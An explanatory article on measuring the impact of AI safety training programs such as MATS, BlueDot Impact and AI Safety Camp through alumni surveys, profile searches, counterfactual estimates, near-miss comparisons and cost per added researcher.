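# Following up alumni of AI safety training programs to measure impact

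## Why follow alumni for years instead of surveying them at the end?

AI safety training programs prepare people to work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. They teach students, engineers, academics and career changers about the field, or place them on a research project with an experienced mentor, in the hope that some will go on to do this work professionally. Most programs last less than six months. A program's success depends on what its participants do afterwards, so several programs have checked on former participants months or years later. An alumni follow-up is any such check, whether by survey, interview or search of public profiles.

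Three programs come up often in this literature. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts applicants into teams that work part-time on a research project. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent researcher's assessment, puts the total at about a hundred hours. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) offers full-time research under a mentor. Its main program in 2024 lasted ten weeks, with a four-month extension for those who wanted to finish their work. BlueDot Impact runs larger online courses. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that it admitted 342 people to that year's course on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

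An end-of-program survey, which participants fill in during the last days, can record what they thought of the program, what they believe they learned and what they plan to do next. But nearly everything a funder would want to know happens later, such as whether participants get a job, have a paper accepted or decide to leave the field, so the survey cannot record it.

Alumni surveyed again months or years later have a current occupation to report. They can also report things that outsiders can't see, such as how much of their job really concerns safety or how long they have been looking for work. But it can be hard to get replies. When MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs in 2024, 72 people (46%) replied.

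A profile search avoids that problem, because the evaluator looks up each person's LinkedIn page, personal website and publications without contacting them. But a job title rarely shows why someone took the job, people who are out of work often leave their last position listed, and some kinds of work leave little public trace. An alumnus of AI Safety Camp, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, recalled that the organizers' spreadsheets had missed a grant for follow-up work until the alumnus told them about it. Evaluators therefore tend to combine profile searches with follow-up surveys. BlueDot did so for its 2022 course, and Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* also uses both a survey and tracking of participants.

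### What a satisfaction score can hide

End-of-program surveys are cheap and tend to give favorable results. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, reported in its 2026 call for applications that fellows rated the program 8.8 out of 10 for quality and 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it to peers. Its net promoter score was 64, meaning that the percentage of respondents who answered 9 or 10 when asked whether they would recommend the program was 64 points higher than the percentage who answered 6 or below. Pivotal cautioned that such scores "could be easily gamed and they're not the same as research impact."

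Pivotal did not explain how one would game end-of-program ratings, but an organizer could hand out the form on the last evening, when participants are fond of one another, or spend money on the parts of the program that feel good. Participants may also rate generously because many will want a reference or an extension from the people they are rating. Even an honest rating describes the participant's experience, which may have little to do with what they can now do.

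A training program can score well on a participant survey without teaching what it set out to teach. A guest article on NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes a training service for farmers whose operators measured it in two ways in 2024. On the perception survey, promoters outnumbered detractors, but a randomized trial found that the service had failed at its main objective of increasing farmers' knowledge of good agricultural practice. Farm training is very different from AI research, and this case doesn't show how often the same thing happens in fellowships.

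### Plans and outcomes in the MATS extension

In AI safety, a useful test is to compare what people said they would do with what they did. MATS made this comparison for its extension that ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. It had chosen the 36 scholars, as it calls its participants, from 50 applicants based on mentor endorsements, research plans and success in securing independent funding. Sixteen of them, mostly based in London, answered a survey towards the end of the extension. Eighteen answered a second survey or gave an interview some months later.

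At the end of the program, scholars were very happy with it, and many called it one of the best professional experiences they had had. About 43% of those surveyed named a job at an existing safety organization as their first choice, and about 56% as their second. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, were another popular goal. Roughly half the respondents rated their certainty about their plans at 7 out of 10 or higher.

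By early December, 11 of the 18 respondents (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The match with their plans was much weaker. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did, though several had tried. One person got a technical job at a lab, but not on safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. MATS could identify four clear successes: a scholar who co-founded a new organization, Decode Research; two who entered or continued a PhD as intended; and one whom a safety organization hired. Independent research was the most common occupation, at 33%, and some of those doing it were still looking for a permanent position.

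Three of the 18 had no paid position. MATS called this a partial failure in how it prepares people to leave, and proposed regular career coaching, backup plans and earlier attention to scholars at risk. The satisfaction ratings would not have prompted these proposals. Other answers in the end-of-program survey did contain a warning, and in hindsight the worries respondents reported predicted outcomes better than their plans did. At least 60% worried about whether they had the experience that technical jobs require, and about how few jobs there were.

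These findings come from so few people that each respondent accounts for nearly six percentage points. The share of the whole cohort working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 18 scholars who did not respond were doing so, to 81%, if all of them were. MATS warns that those who replied may not represent the rest, although it adds that the findings fit its staff's observations. It also did not publish how many scholars answered both times, so the number of people whose plans and outcomes it could compare is unknown.

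The write-up also seems inconsistent in places. MATS gives the interval as about five months in most places and three months in one, but July 25 to early December is a little over four. Its summary puts 6% of respondents at technical safety organizations, while the body puts about 17% at "established orgs", which may be a wider category or a mistake. In a sample of 18, that gap is two people, but the two figures give quite different impressions of the job market. The summary can also be read to mean that 57% of those who published anything got into a conference, whereas in the body, 57% of the entire cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

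### How long to wait, and whom to count

Four months is early to measure outcomes, because hiring rounds take time and most PhD programs admit students once a year. A scholar who submitted a paper to the NeurIPS machine learning conference in May 2024 was still waiting for a decision when the extension ended in July. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that the program's most important results, by which he means new research organizations, leading roles on safety teams and research that defines a field, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. The December check came before that period began. Some of the three unemployed scholars may have found work in the new year, and some of the employed ones may have lost their jobs. Generation, a nonprofit that trains people for jobs, tracks its graduates for up to five years to see whether they stay employed.

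How long to wait before following up also depends on who took part. In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a ten-week online course called ML Safety Scholars. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that half of the graduates were in their first or second year of university that fall. A check six months later would have found most of those students still at university, regardless of the course's effect on them.

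Besides waiting long enough, a sound follow-up needs a baseline from before the program starts. BlueDot asked applicants for their CVs, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. It could later tell from these forms that 18 of the 342 people it admitted were already working in the field. Without the forms, those 18 would have looked like successes of the course.

Organizers also need to decide beforehand what will count as success. The MATS extension shows how much depends on this definition. Someone doing unpaid independent research might count as working in AI safety or as unemployed, and a PhD student might count or not, depending on the thesis. An evaluator who decides such cases after seeing the data can choose definitions that make the program look better, perhaps without meaning to.

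Everyone should be surveyed at the same interval after finishing the program. Universities routinely do this. For example, UMass Amherst's *Student Outcomes* describes the class of 2025 in its first six months after graduation. The 2024 MATS alumni survey reached people from the winter 2021–22 and summer 2023 programs at the same time, so a single percentage for all of them combines results from people who had been out for about two years with results from people who had been out for less than one.

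Programs should also measure results as a share of everyone who started. ML Safety Scholars had 63 graduates, and another 41 students dropped out. Of the graduates, 44 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem. That is 70% of the graduates but 42% of all 104 students who started, though the second figure would be higher if some dropouts also changed their minds, and that survey didn't include them. If a program loses touch with people later, it can at least publish how many. UMass Amherst publishes a "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose outcome it knows, which was 79% for the class of 2025, compared with an average of 55% at other colleges the year before. An AI safety program could publish the same figure with almost no extra work.

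### What the end-of-program survey does better

Programs still need an end-of-program survey, because participants are easier to reach while they are still in the room or at least reading their messages. Woodside got a reply from all 63 graduates. The survey was anonymous, but to receive the last part of their stipend, students had to confirm on a separate, named form that they had completed it. A later survey is unlikely to match this response rate. Surveying at the end doesn't always get more replies, though. The MATS extension got fewer answers at the end of the program (16) than it did months later (18).

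Surveys at the end of a program also reach people while their memories are fresh. Graduates of ML Safety Scholars could report that the deep learning weeks went too fast, and that other students often kept their cameras off in the online discussion groups, leaving no one to talk to. Few people would remember such details two years later, and organizers can use them right away. Woodside drew up changes for any future edition from this feedback, but still wrote that the "real test" would come when the program later asked its students what they were doing.

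Repeated surveys also record people's plans while they still hold them, a use that organizers seem to overlook. Someone who wanted a job at a frontier lab in July and is happily writing a thesis by December may well remember having wanted to write the thesis all along. MATS could compare plans with outcomes only because it had kept the answers people gave in July.

A drawback of long follow-ups is that the program keeps changing in the meantime. BlueDot Impact surveyed its 2022 alumni in January 2024. By its own account, the 2022 curriculum was a fixed list of resources with a few open-ended questions, and the organizers did not know who was doing the reading or attending. By the time it published the results, BlueDot had rebuilt the exercises, begun to track attendance and hired regular teaching staff. It expects its newer courses to do more good than the old one. That may be right, but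 the careers of the 2022 alumni cannot confirm it, and a donor who reads the results is deciding whether to fund a newer course that those alumni did not take.

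## How many alumni still work in AI safety, and how certain is the figure?

Most alumni follow-ups mainly report a retention figure, the share of a cohort that counts as working in AI safety on the date of the check. BlueDot's figure for its 2022 course is 36%, while MATS and a study of nine fellowships report close to 80%. Part of that gap is probably real, because BlueDot offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants, while a competitive full-time fellowship can choose people already committed to the field. But the figures also have different denominators. BlueDot included everyone it admitted, while the 2024 MATS survey covered only alumni who replied, and the study of nine fellowships covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

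### Three published figures

In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs to describe their current work. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Control research is meant to stop an AI system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people. One person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

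From its January 2024 survey and an online search for signs of work motivated by AI safety, BlueDot Impact concluded that 123 of the 342 people it had admitted were working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, but 123 divided by 342 is 36%. Eighteen of the 342 were already in the field when they applied. Subtracting them leaves 105 newcomers, or 32% of the 324 applicants admitted from outside the field. This assumes that all 18 were still in the field two years later, which BlueDot doesn't discuss.

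Christopher Clay's *Where Do AI Safety Fellows Go?* has the broadest coverage, with 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine AI safety and governance fellowships. MATS accounted for 218 of the profiles, and the other fellowships included GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. About 80% of the participants were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and advises readers to treat the result as a rough indication. Clay also estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

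### Alumni who didn't reply

The MATS survey could have a large non-response bias, which is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Its 72 replies and 46% response rate imply about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. The share of all alumni working in AI safety would be 36% (56 of 157) if none of those 85 did, and 90% (141 of 157) if all of them did.

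Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about the alumni who didn't reply. If they were half as likely as respondents to be in the field (39% instead of 78%), they would add about 33 people to the 56 and bring the share to 57%. A conventional margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way for 72 people picked at random, but it doesn't address this problem because these 72 chose to answer.

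People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, and some may find it embarrassing. But someone with a demanding job at a safety organization may also ignore a survey that an unemployed researcher answers in the hope of a job lead. Some disappointed people did reply in 2024. One wrote that MATS had slowed their interest in the field, and another had applied for AI safety positions for years and was starting to doubt that they would make much difference.

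On balance, the bias probably inflates the figure. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and according to an unsigned analysis, the 123 replies were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. That analysis is a poor source for a newer retention figure because its summary puts the share of respondents at AI safety organizations at 50% to 80% or more, depending on the cohort, while its table gives 83% to 100%.

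At least half of the early MATS alumni were in the field in 2024 if about 27% or more of the 85 non-respondents were. That seems likely, since MATS had selected them to do full-time alignment research. The share reaches 80% only if about 82% of the non-respondents were in the field, which is a higher rate than among those who replied.

With fewer replies, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. For AI Safety Camp, Arb Research had 24 survey responses from 249 participants. Four of the 24 (17%) believed that the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Arb also calculated a rate of 1.6% by assuming that the camp was pivotal for none of the non-respondents. Assuming that it was pivotal for all of them would give 92%.

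Outsiders can't do this arithmetic for most programs. Evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them for *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* (2026), and only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

### Alumni whom a profile search misses

A profile search doesn't depend on replies, but it misses alumni the evaluator can't find. Clay could include only those who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimated that they made up between a third and a half of all alumni. That coverage is no better than the MATS survey's. If none of the other alumni worked in AI safety, the share for all alumni of the nine fellowships would be between 27% and 40%, and if all of them did, it would be at least 90%.

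Clay found 218 profiles from MATS, but *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Ryan Kidd, gives the number of MATS alumni as 446. A commenter on Clay's post suggested two explanations for the difference. Alumni who have left the field may drop MATS from their profiles because their new employers wouldn't recognize the name, and senior people in AI safety may remove it to get fewer messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first explanation was more likely, in which case the 80% figure is too high.

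Clay's 80% is also higher because it includes people who are still in an AI safety fellowship. They are all working on AI safety now, but some may stop when the fellowship ends.

The result was close to the retention rate MATS reports for its own alumni, which Clay found encouraging. However, a third of Clay's profiles come from MATS, which makes the match weaker evidence. Clay also agreed with a skeptical reader that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships retained people as well as MATS does.

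In a comment on the 2024 results, MATS called its survey data incomplete and said it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up, which was usually public information. This search starts from a full list of participants, so it avoids Clay's dependence on who mentions the program. In 2026, Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis and pointed readers to the 2024 survey in the meantime.

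BlueDot also worked from a full list, but its figure is still subject to errors from outdated profiles, which can raise it, and from profiles with little detail, which lower it. The denominator lowers it further because the 342 people counted are everyone BlueDot offered a place. BlueDot kept no reliable attendance records in 2022, so it can't exclude those who never turned up. For people who finished the course, 36% is therefore probably too low, unless BlueDot was generous about what it accepted as evidence of safety work.

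None of these figures shows how long alumni stay in the field. An alumnus who joined a safety organization last week counts the same as one who has been there for two years, and one who left after 18 months counts the same as one who never entered the field. Clay lists retention one, two and three years after a fellowship as a question for future work.

### What counts as working in AI safety

Even if every alumnus answered, the figure would depend on what counts as working in AI safety. In the MATS survey, the largest difference comes from whether independent research counts. Counting only people with a job or an internship lowers the share of respondents from 78% to 49%, and also lowers every estimate for all alumni. MATS does not report how many of the independent researchers had funding.

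| Who counts as working in AI safety | Share of the 72 respondents | Share of all 157 if no non-respondent counts | If non-respondents are half as likely to count | If every non-respondent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a job or internship, plus independent researchers | 78% | 36% | 57% | 90% |
| People with a job or internship only | 49% | 22% | 35% | 76% |

Funders have good reason to count independent researchers if they want more alignment research, but not if they want to know whether the field has jobs for the people it trains. Publications are an imperfect alternative measure. Although 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and these posts vary a great deal in how much work they involve.

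The figure also depends on how part-time work is counted. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports 61% retention, or 83% when it includes people who did only some safety-related work. BlueDot counted only roughly full-time work, while the categories in the 2024 MATS survey did not mention hours. One alumnus described working as a postdoc on other topics and thinking about alignment in their spare time, and could reasonably have chosen more than one category.

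Jobs at frontier labs are the hardest to classify. Alumni on safety teams there generally chose alignment or control in the MATS survey, though some also chose capabilities. MATS first reported five people in capabilities, or 7%, but later corrected this to one of 72, or 1.4%. Two of the five had not completed the program in the period the survey covered, and two others had first answered in September 2024, too late for the dataset behind the published statistics.

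MATS also calculated the share of alumni working in capabilities with the two late answers included, and got 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. It considered this figure misleading because several other alumni had also answered late, and adding only the two in capabilities would overstate their share.

The three people's descriptions of their work are less clear-cut than the label. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Another gave their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic." In pretraining, a language model learns from enormous amounts of text, and better pretraining generally produces a more capable model. Someone who thinks the world is safer with a safety-minded company at the frontier might count both jobs as safety work, while someone who thinks faster progress is the main danger would count them as a harmful effect of the program. The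 third person was at a business incubator, working on startups to boost AI safety, which sounds more like safety work than capabilities work.

Clay's 4.5%, about 30 people, excludes anyone explicitly on a safety team. Clay did not state whether these people are part of the 80% in AI safety. If they are, a stricter definition that left them out would lower the 80% by four or five points.

### Estimating the missing answers

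Late replies can give some idea of what non-respondents would have said, since people who take months to answer may resemble those who never do. Of the three eligible alumni who reported capabilities work to MATS, two answered late. MATS did not publish the total number of late replies, so readers cannot tell whether capabilities work was more common among late respondents. A separate retention figure for this group would also have been useful.

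In 2026, prompted by Thomas-Walters's audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, published an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application. In a comment on *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?*, ML4Good said that the assessment gives the alumni survey's response rate and extrapolates its results to alumni who did not respond. It had also chosen its outcome measures before sending out the survey.

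This kind of extrapolation replaces the two extreme assumptions with one in between, like the one behind the 57% figure for MATS. The result is only as reliable as the evidence for that assumption. Late replies could provide some evidence, but looking up the non-respondents would provide more. The 2024 MATS survey had about 85 non-respondents, a quarter of the number of people BlueDot looked up.

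ML4Good also tries to reduce the number of missing answers by having participants commit, before a bootcamp starts, to completing surveys after it. They don't sign anything, because ML4Good thought formal agreements would only make more work for its staff. The timing is sensible, since people who will later leave the field make the promise while they are still keen. The promise is hard to enforce, though. Woodside could tie part of a stipend to the end-of-program survey, but a program has nothing similar to withhold from alumni two years later.

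## How many would have entered the field without the program?

Retention figures count every alumnus in the field, including those who would have entered it without the program. A program's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For a single alumnus, this may be a conversion (they would otherwise never have entered AI safety), an acceleration (they would have entered anyway, but later or less well prepared), or nothing. Evaluators can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, so they have to estimate the other.

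### Asking alumni

The easiest method is to ask alumni what would have happened without the program. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked how the program had affected their publications, and 78% answered that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. On a separate question about timing, 10% thought MATS had sped up publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

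MATS combined "possibly" and "probably" into one figure, so readers can't tell how many alumni were fairly sure and how many just couldn't rule it out. MATS also gives the 78% as a share of respondents, but only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the true base is presumably the 49 or so who had. Publications are also an imperfect proxy for careers, because someone who would not have written that particular paper might have written a different one elsewhere.

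The free-text answers are more informative but less tidy. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research, a safety organization, would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research group, thought that something like its agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. An alumnus who had organized two conferences gave three answers that can't all be true of the same conference: that the conferences probably would not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months.

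Economists have tested this kind of self-assessment on job programs that also ran randomized experiments, so the true average effect is known fairly well. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found essentially no relationship between participants' judgments and measured effects in two of three American programs, and a modest one in the third. Their earlier presentation, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2012), gives results by group for a federal training program whose participants were asked whether it had helped them get a job or do better at one.

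| Group | Said the program helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 ($379) |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 ($236) |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 ($463) |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 ($295) |

Young women were the most positive about their training but had no measurable gains from it. Four groups are too few to show much, but finer comparisons within each group also found no relationship between participants' answers and measured gains. The answers were related to the type of training participants had received, what they earned afterwards and, in many cases, how much their situation had improved. Smith and colleagues concluded that people use such visible facts as a substitute for the comparison they can't make. A MATS alumnus who had weeks of full-time mentoring and now has a good job has the same kinds of reasons to credit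 MATS, whether or not the program made a difference.

Better wording may help a little. In the program where answers bore some relation to the measured effects, a Connecticut welfare reform, participants were asked whether its time limit had made them go to work sooner than they otherwise would have. That question is about timing and has a definite outcome, so MATS's figures on months gained may deserve more trust than its 78%. Smith and colleagues also proposed asking respondents for the percent chance that they would be employed today without the program. An evaluator could then subtract the average answer from the share who are actually employed.

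But McKenzie (2016), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked entrants in a business plan competition similar questions. Winners, who received about $50,000 each on average, overestimated how much winning had raised their chance of running a business and how much it had helped their firms grow. Entrants' beliefs also didn't show which groups had benefited most. AI safety researchers might be better at estimating such effects than entrepreneurs or job seekers, but no one has checked.

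Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, is more confident. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, cites the funder's larger surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk as evidence that past programs had large and predictable effects on them. Those people may be right about their own careers, but their testimony has the weaknesses of any self-report, and conversations with people in the field leave out the participants who never entered it.

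Laura Thomas-Walters, whose 2026 audit covered 17 programs, drew the opposite conclusion from another answer in the MATS survey. Thirty percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research without the program, so MATS may be crediting its training with results that come from whom it selects.

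That is plausible, but the 30% is weak evidence for it. Willingness to work unpaid depends on savings as well as motivation. It also shows how much alumni valued the program, and people tend to value a program most when they have no good alternative. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. If so, motivation alone often isn't enough. MATS could test the inference with its existing data by checking whether the 30% were less likely than other alumni to say their work depended on the program.

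### Comparing alumni before and after

AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research that appeared in January 2024. Arb disclosed that it has two directors who are alumni of the camp. It described the investigation by lead author Sam Holton as independent, though the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication.

Holton's team traced the careers of 101 participants in camps 4 to 6, which all took place online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Twenty-one of them (21%) had published nothing before the camp and at least one piece on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew directly from it. To be more conservative, Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people (8%) who had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp.

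In Arb's survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, and another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Arb trusted the tracking more than the survey and estimated a conversion rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. Holton had expected almost no true changes of direction but found several.

The survey evidence is even weaker than it looks, because Arb refers to five "pivotal" respondents in one passage and four in another, and it presents its own co-founder, Gavin Leech, as typical of them.

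The stated range is also too narrow. For 8 people out of 101, chance variation alone gives a 70% interval of roughly 5 to 11%, so the stated range leaves almost no room for error in judging why those eight changed course. Arb could have erred in either direction. A newcomer to research might have entered AI safety anyway, as Arb acknowledges, since the camp attracts people who are already interested. But the filter excluded experienced AI researchers, some of whom the camp may have persuaded to switch to safety. Counting publications also misses anyone who went into policy or operations.

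BlueDot Impact used application forms instead of publication records. Of the 105 people who entered the field after its 2022 course, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot thinks the course sped up their entry. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though it counts all 20 in its conclusion. If the course converted 11 to 20 people, that would be 3 to 6% of the 324 people BlueDot admitted from outside the field, which is not far from Arb's estimate for the camp.

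This split depends heavily on what people wrote in a form. Many people who say they want to change careers never do, so some of the 85 may be conversions. The 20 with no such plan had still applied for a course on AI alignment, which suggests some interest. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the applications and BlueDot's check in January 2024, and may have drawn people into the field whether or not they took a course.

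Before-and-after comparisons have failed badly when researchers could check them. *Evaluating entrepreneurship training* (Fairlie, 2023) analyzed an American experiment in which 4,197 people applied for free training in starting or running a business, and organizers offered it to a random half. Business ownership rose by 20 to 25 percentage points among those who received the training. A before-and-after comparison would have credited that rise to the training, but comparison with the control group showed that the training had no lasting effect.

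Six months after the draw, training had raised business ownership by 13 percentage points, but by 18 months the difference had disappeared. Acceleration would produce this pattern, with trained people starting businesses sooner and untrained people catching up later.

Fairlie then tried to reproduce the experiment's result by comparing members of the control group who had found training elsewhere with those who hadn't, adjusting for income, family business experience, credit problems and personality traits. Even after these adjustments, the comparison showed a gain of 21 to 22 percentage points in business ownership. People who seek out training evidently differ from those who don't in ways that a long questionnaire doesn't capture, and Arb and BlueDot had much less information than such a questionnaire provides.

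Publication counts are also a problem because young researchers publish more as they get older. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners of Russian grants in medicine with rejected applicants and found that the winners' output grew no faster. Pooling this result with similar studies from four other countries gave a small effect, which the analysis attributed to scientists maturing who had already been publishing often. Some of Arb's 21 first-time authors must have published because they had reached the age at which researchers usually do.

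Many people also attend more than one program. One camp alumnus took BlueDot's course at the same time and then attended MATS twice. The camp's organizers list two founders of Apollo Research among their alumni, while a MATS alumnus credits MATS with Apollo's existence. Both claims could be true if Apollo needed both programs, but a funder who added up the programs' results would count Apollo twice. A camp organizer wrote in 2024 that a second Arb report would address this double counting by asking the alumni concerned, but the report doesn't seem to have come out.

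### Comparing with rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, and found that none had published any comparison group. Thomas-Walters added that every program that mentions a counterfactual relies on self-reports, which is slightly unfair to Arb and BlueDot, since both also checked people's records. Programs could use rejected applicants as a comparison group. Competitive programs turn away most of their applicants and, according to Thomas-Walters, score them and keep their contact details. Even BlueDot made no offer to 108 applicants in 2022, when it accepted most people.

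A comparison between everyone admitted and everyone rejected would flatter the program, which presumably picked the stronger candidates. Thomas-Walters therefore proposed a regression discontinuity design, which concentrates on people close to the admission threshold. Let *S* be an applicant's score and *c* the threshold, and let *Y* equal 1 if the applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision and 0 otherwise. The effect of admission at the threshold is then

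effect = lim(*s*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] − lim(*s*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *S* = *s*]

The first term is the expected outcome as scores approach the threshold from above, and the second is the expected outcome as they approach it from below. In practice, the evaluator fits a line or curve to the outcomes on each side and measures the gap between the two at the threshold. Suppose the share working in AI safety rises gradually with the score, reaches 52% just below the threshold and starts at 60% just above it. The gradual rise reflects differences between applicants, and the jump of 8 percentage points is the effect of being admitted. This works only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If staff raise the scores of applicants they like to get them admitted, the jump will also include the effect of the qualities staff liked.

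*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this design to a Dutch program that awards grants to recent PhDs. Applicants just above the funding threshold received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it. Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often for later grants. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* also found that British award winners later raised more research income, but overall it found no other difference in academic output.

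The Dutch result also shows a complication for AI safety. If rejection discourages people, the difference between admits and applicants who scored just below the threshold includes the harm of rejection as well as the benefit of admission. Rejection can also have the opposite effect. *Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of American scientists who narrowly won or lost a major grant, found that the losers were more likely to drop out, but those who persisted did better in the long run than the winners.

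Applicants who were narrowly rejected may also get into another fellowship. Comparing them with alumni would then measure what one program adds when several others are available, which is useful to that program's funders but understates the effect of training as a whole.

The biggest practical obstacle is small sample size. Suppose that 80% of admits and 60% of near-misses end up in the field. Even a simple comparison would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shares were 80% and 70%, it would need about 290 in each group. ARENA, a technical training program, takes around 30 people at a time, so it would need three cohorts in the first case and ten in the second, even if every participant could be included in the comparison. A regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it relies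 on those near the admission threshold.

Thomas-Walters accepts that most programs are too small to do this alone and suggests pooling them, though the results wouldn't show which ones work. A small study could also mislead. With 80 people per group, a real difference between 80% and 70% would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten, and readers might take a non-significant result as proof that the program had failed.

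### Objections to near-miss studies and lotteries

A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, objected that a near-miss study focuses on the wrong people. The commenter argued that a bootcamp of 15 exists mostly for its best three participants, and roughly estimated that those three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The study would leave them out of its comparison. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make the most difference to marginal applicants.

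Neither of them has data. The founders who credit MATS with their organizations were presumably among its stronger participants, which counts a little against Thomas-Walters's reply, but their accounts are again self-reports. Thomas-Walters concedes that the design is better suited to deciding whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60 than to deciding whether it should exist.

Kidd objected that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and does not claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. A single check at 18 months could entirely miss how much sooner they entered, just as it would have missed the early gain in Fairlie's experiment. Thomas-Walters's answer was to measure the time until each applicant's first job in the field. This is a good measure because the evaluator can find it in the same public profiles.

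Mentors choose the fellows at MATS, so there may be no single score with a single threshold, and each mentor's own ranking covers few people. Programs that do use one score may also have trouble if panel members interpret the criteria differently or the standard changes between rounds. If several people scored the same application, a program can at least check how closely they agreed.

A lottery among strong applicants would avoid most of these problems, because only chance would determine who got in. One commenter suggested that MATS try it for a single round. Kidd thought the drawbacks were too great, arguing that if advanced AI is only a few years away, every cohort matters, weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time, and the results would take too long to arrive. Others thought a lottery would be unfair to the best applicants.

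How much a lottery would lower the quality of a cohort depends on how well selectors can tell applicants apart. *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) found that judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition had no correlation with firms' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. MATS mentors may well be better at judging research talent. But a program could admit its clear favorites as usual and draw lots only for the last places, among applicants its selectors can barely tell apart. With 20 such places and 40 candidates for them in each cohort, after four cohorts it would have 80 people admitted by lottery and 80 turned away to compare them with.

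A retrospective study of near-misses is less disruptive, since it doesn't change who gets in or require mentors to accept anyone they didn't choose. The programs would need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal basis for using their scores this way. One critic pointed out that a program could abuse the method by running the analysis privately and releasing it only if the result was good. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the outcome definitions and the analysis plan before anyone sees the data, and having applicants' careers classified by someone who doesn't know which of them got in. A program could still withhold a bad result, but outsiders would know the study existed and could ask what happened to it.

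## Are the added researchers worth what the programs cost?

To judge whether a program is worth paying for, a funder who knew its exact conversion rate would still need to know what it costs and what else the money could buy. Arb Research estimated that running AI Safety Camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, and combined this with its estimate that the camp converts 5 to 10% of participants.

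| Cost per 100 participants | Cost per new researcher if 5% convert | Cost per new researcher if 10% convert |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb used the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000, as its main range. These pair the cheap camp with the low conversion rate and the expensive camp with the high one. That makes sense if spending more raises the conversion rate, but Arb gave no evidence that it does. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, mostly because of the difference in budgets, so a funder who knows what a particular camp will spend can narrow the range a good deal.

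Arb compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers. Grants that paid people to build their skills averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every one of those grants had produced a researcher who would otherwise never have entered the field, the camp would have cost about the same or less per added researcher.

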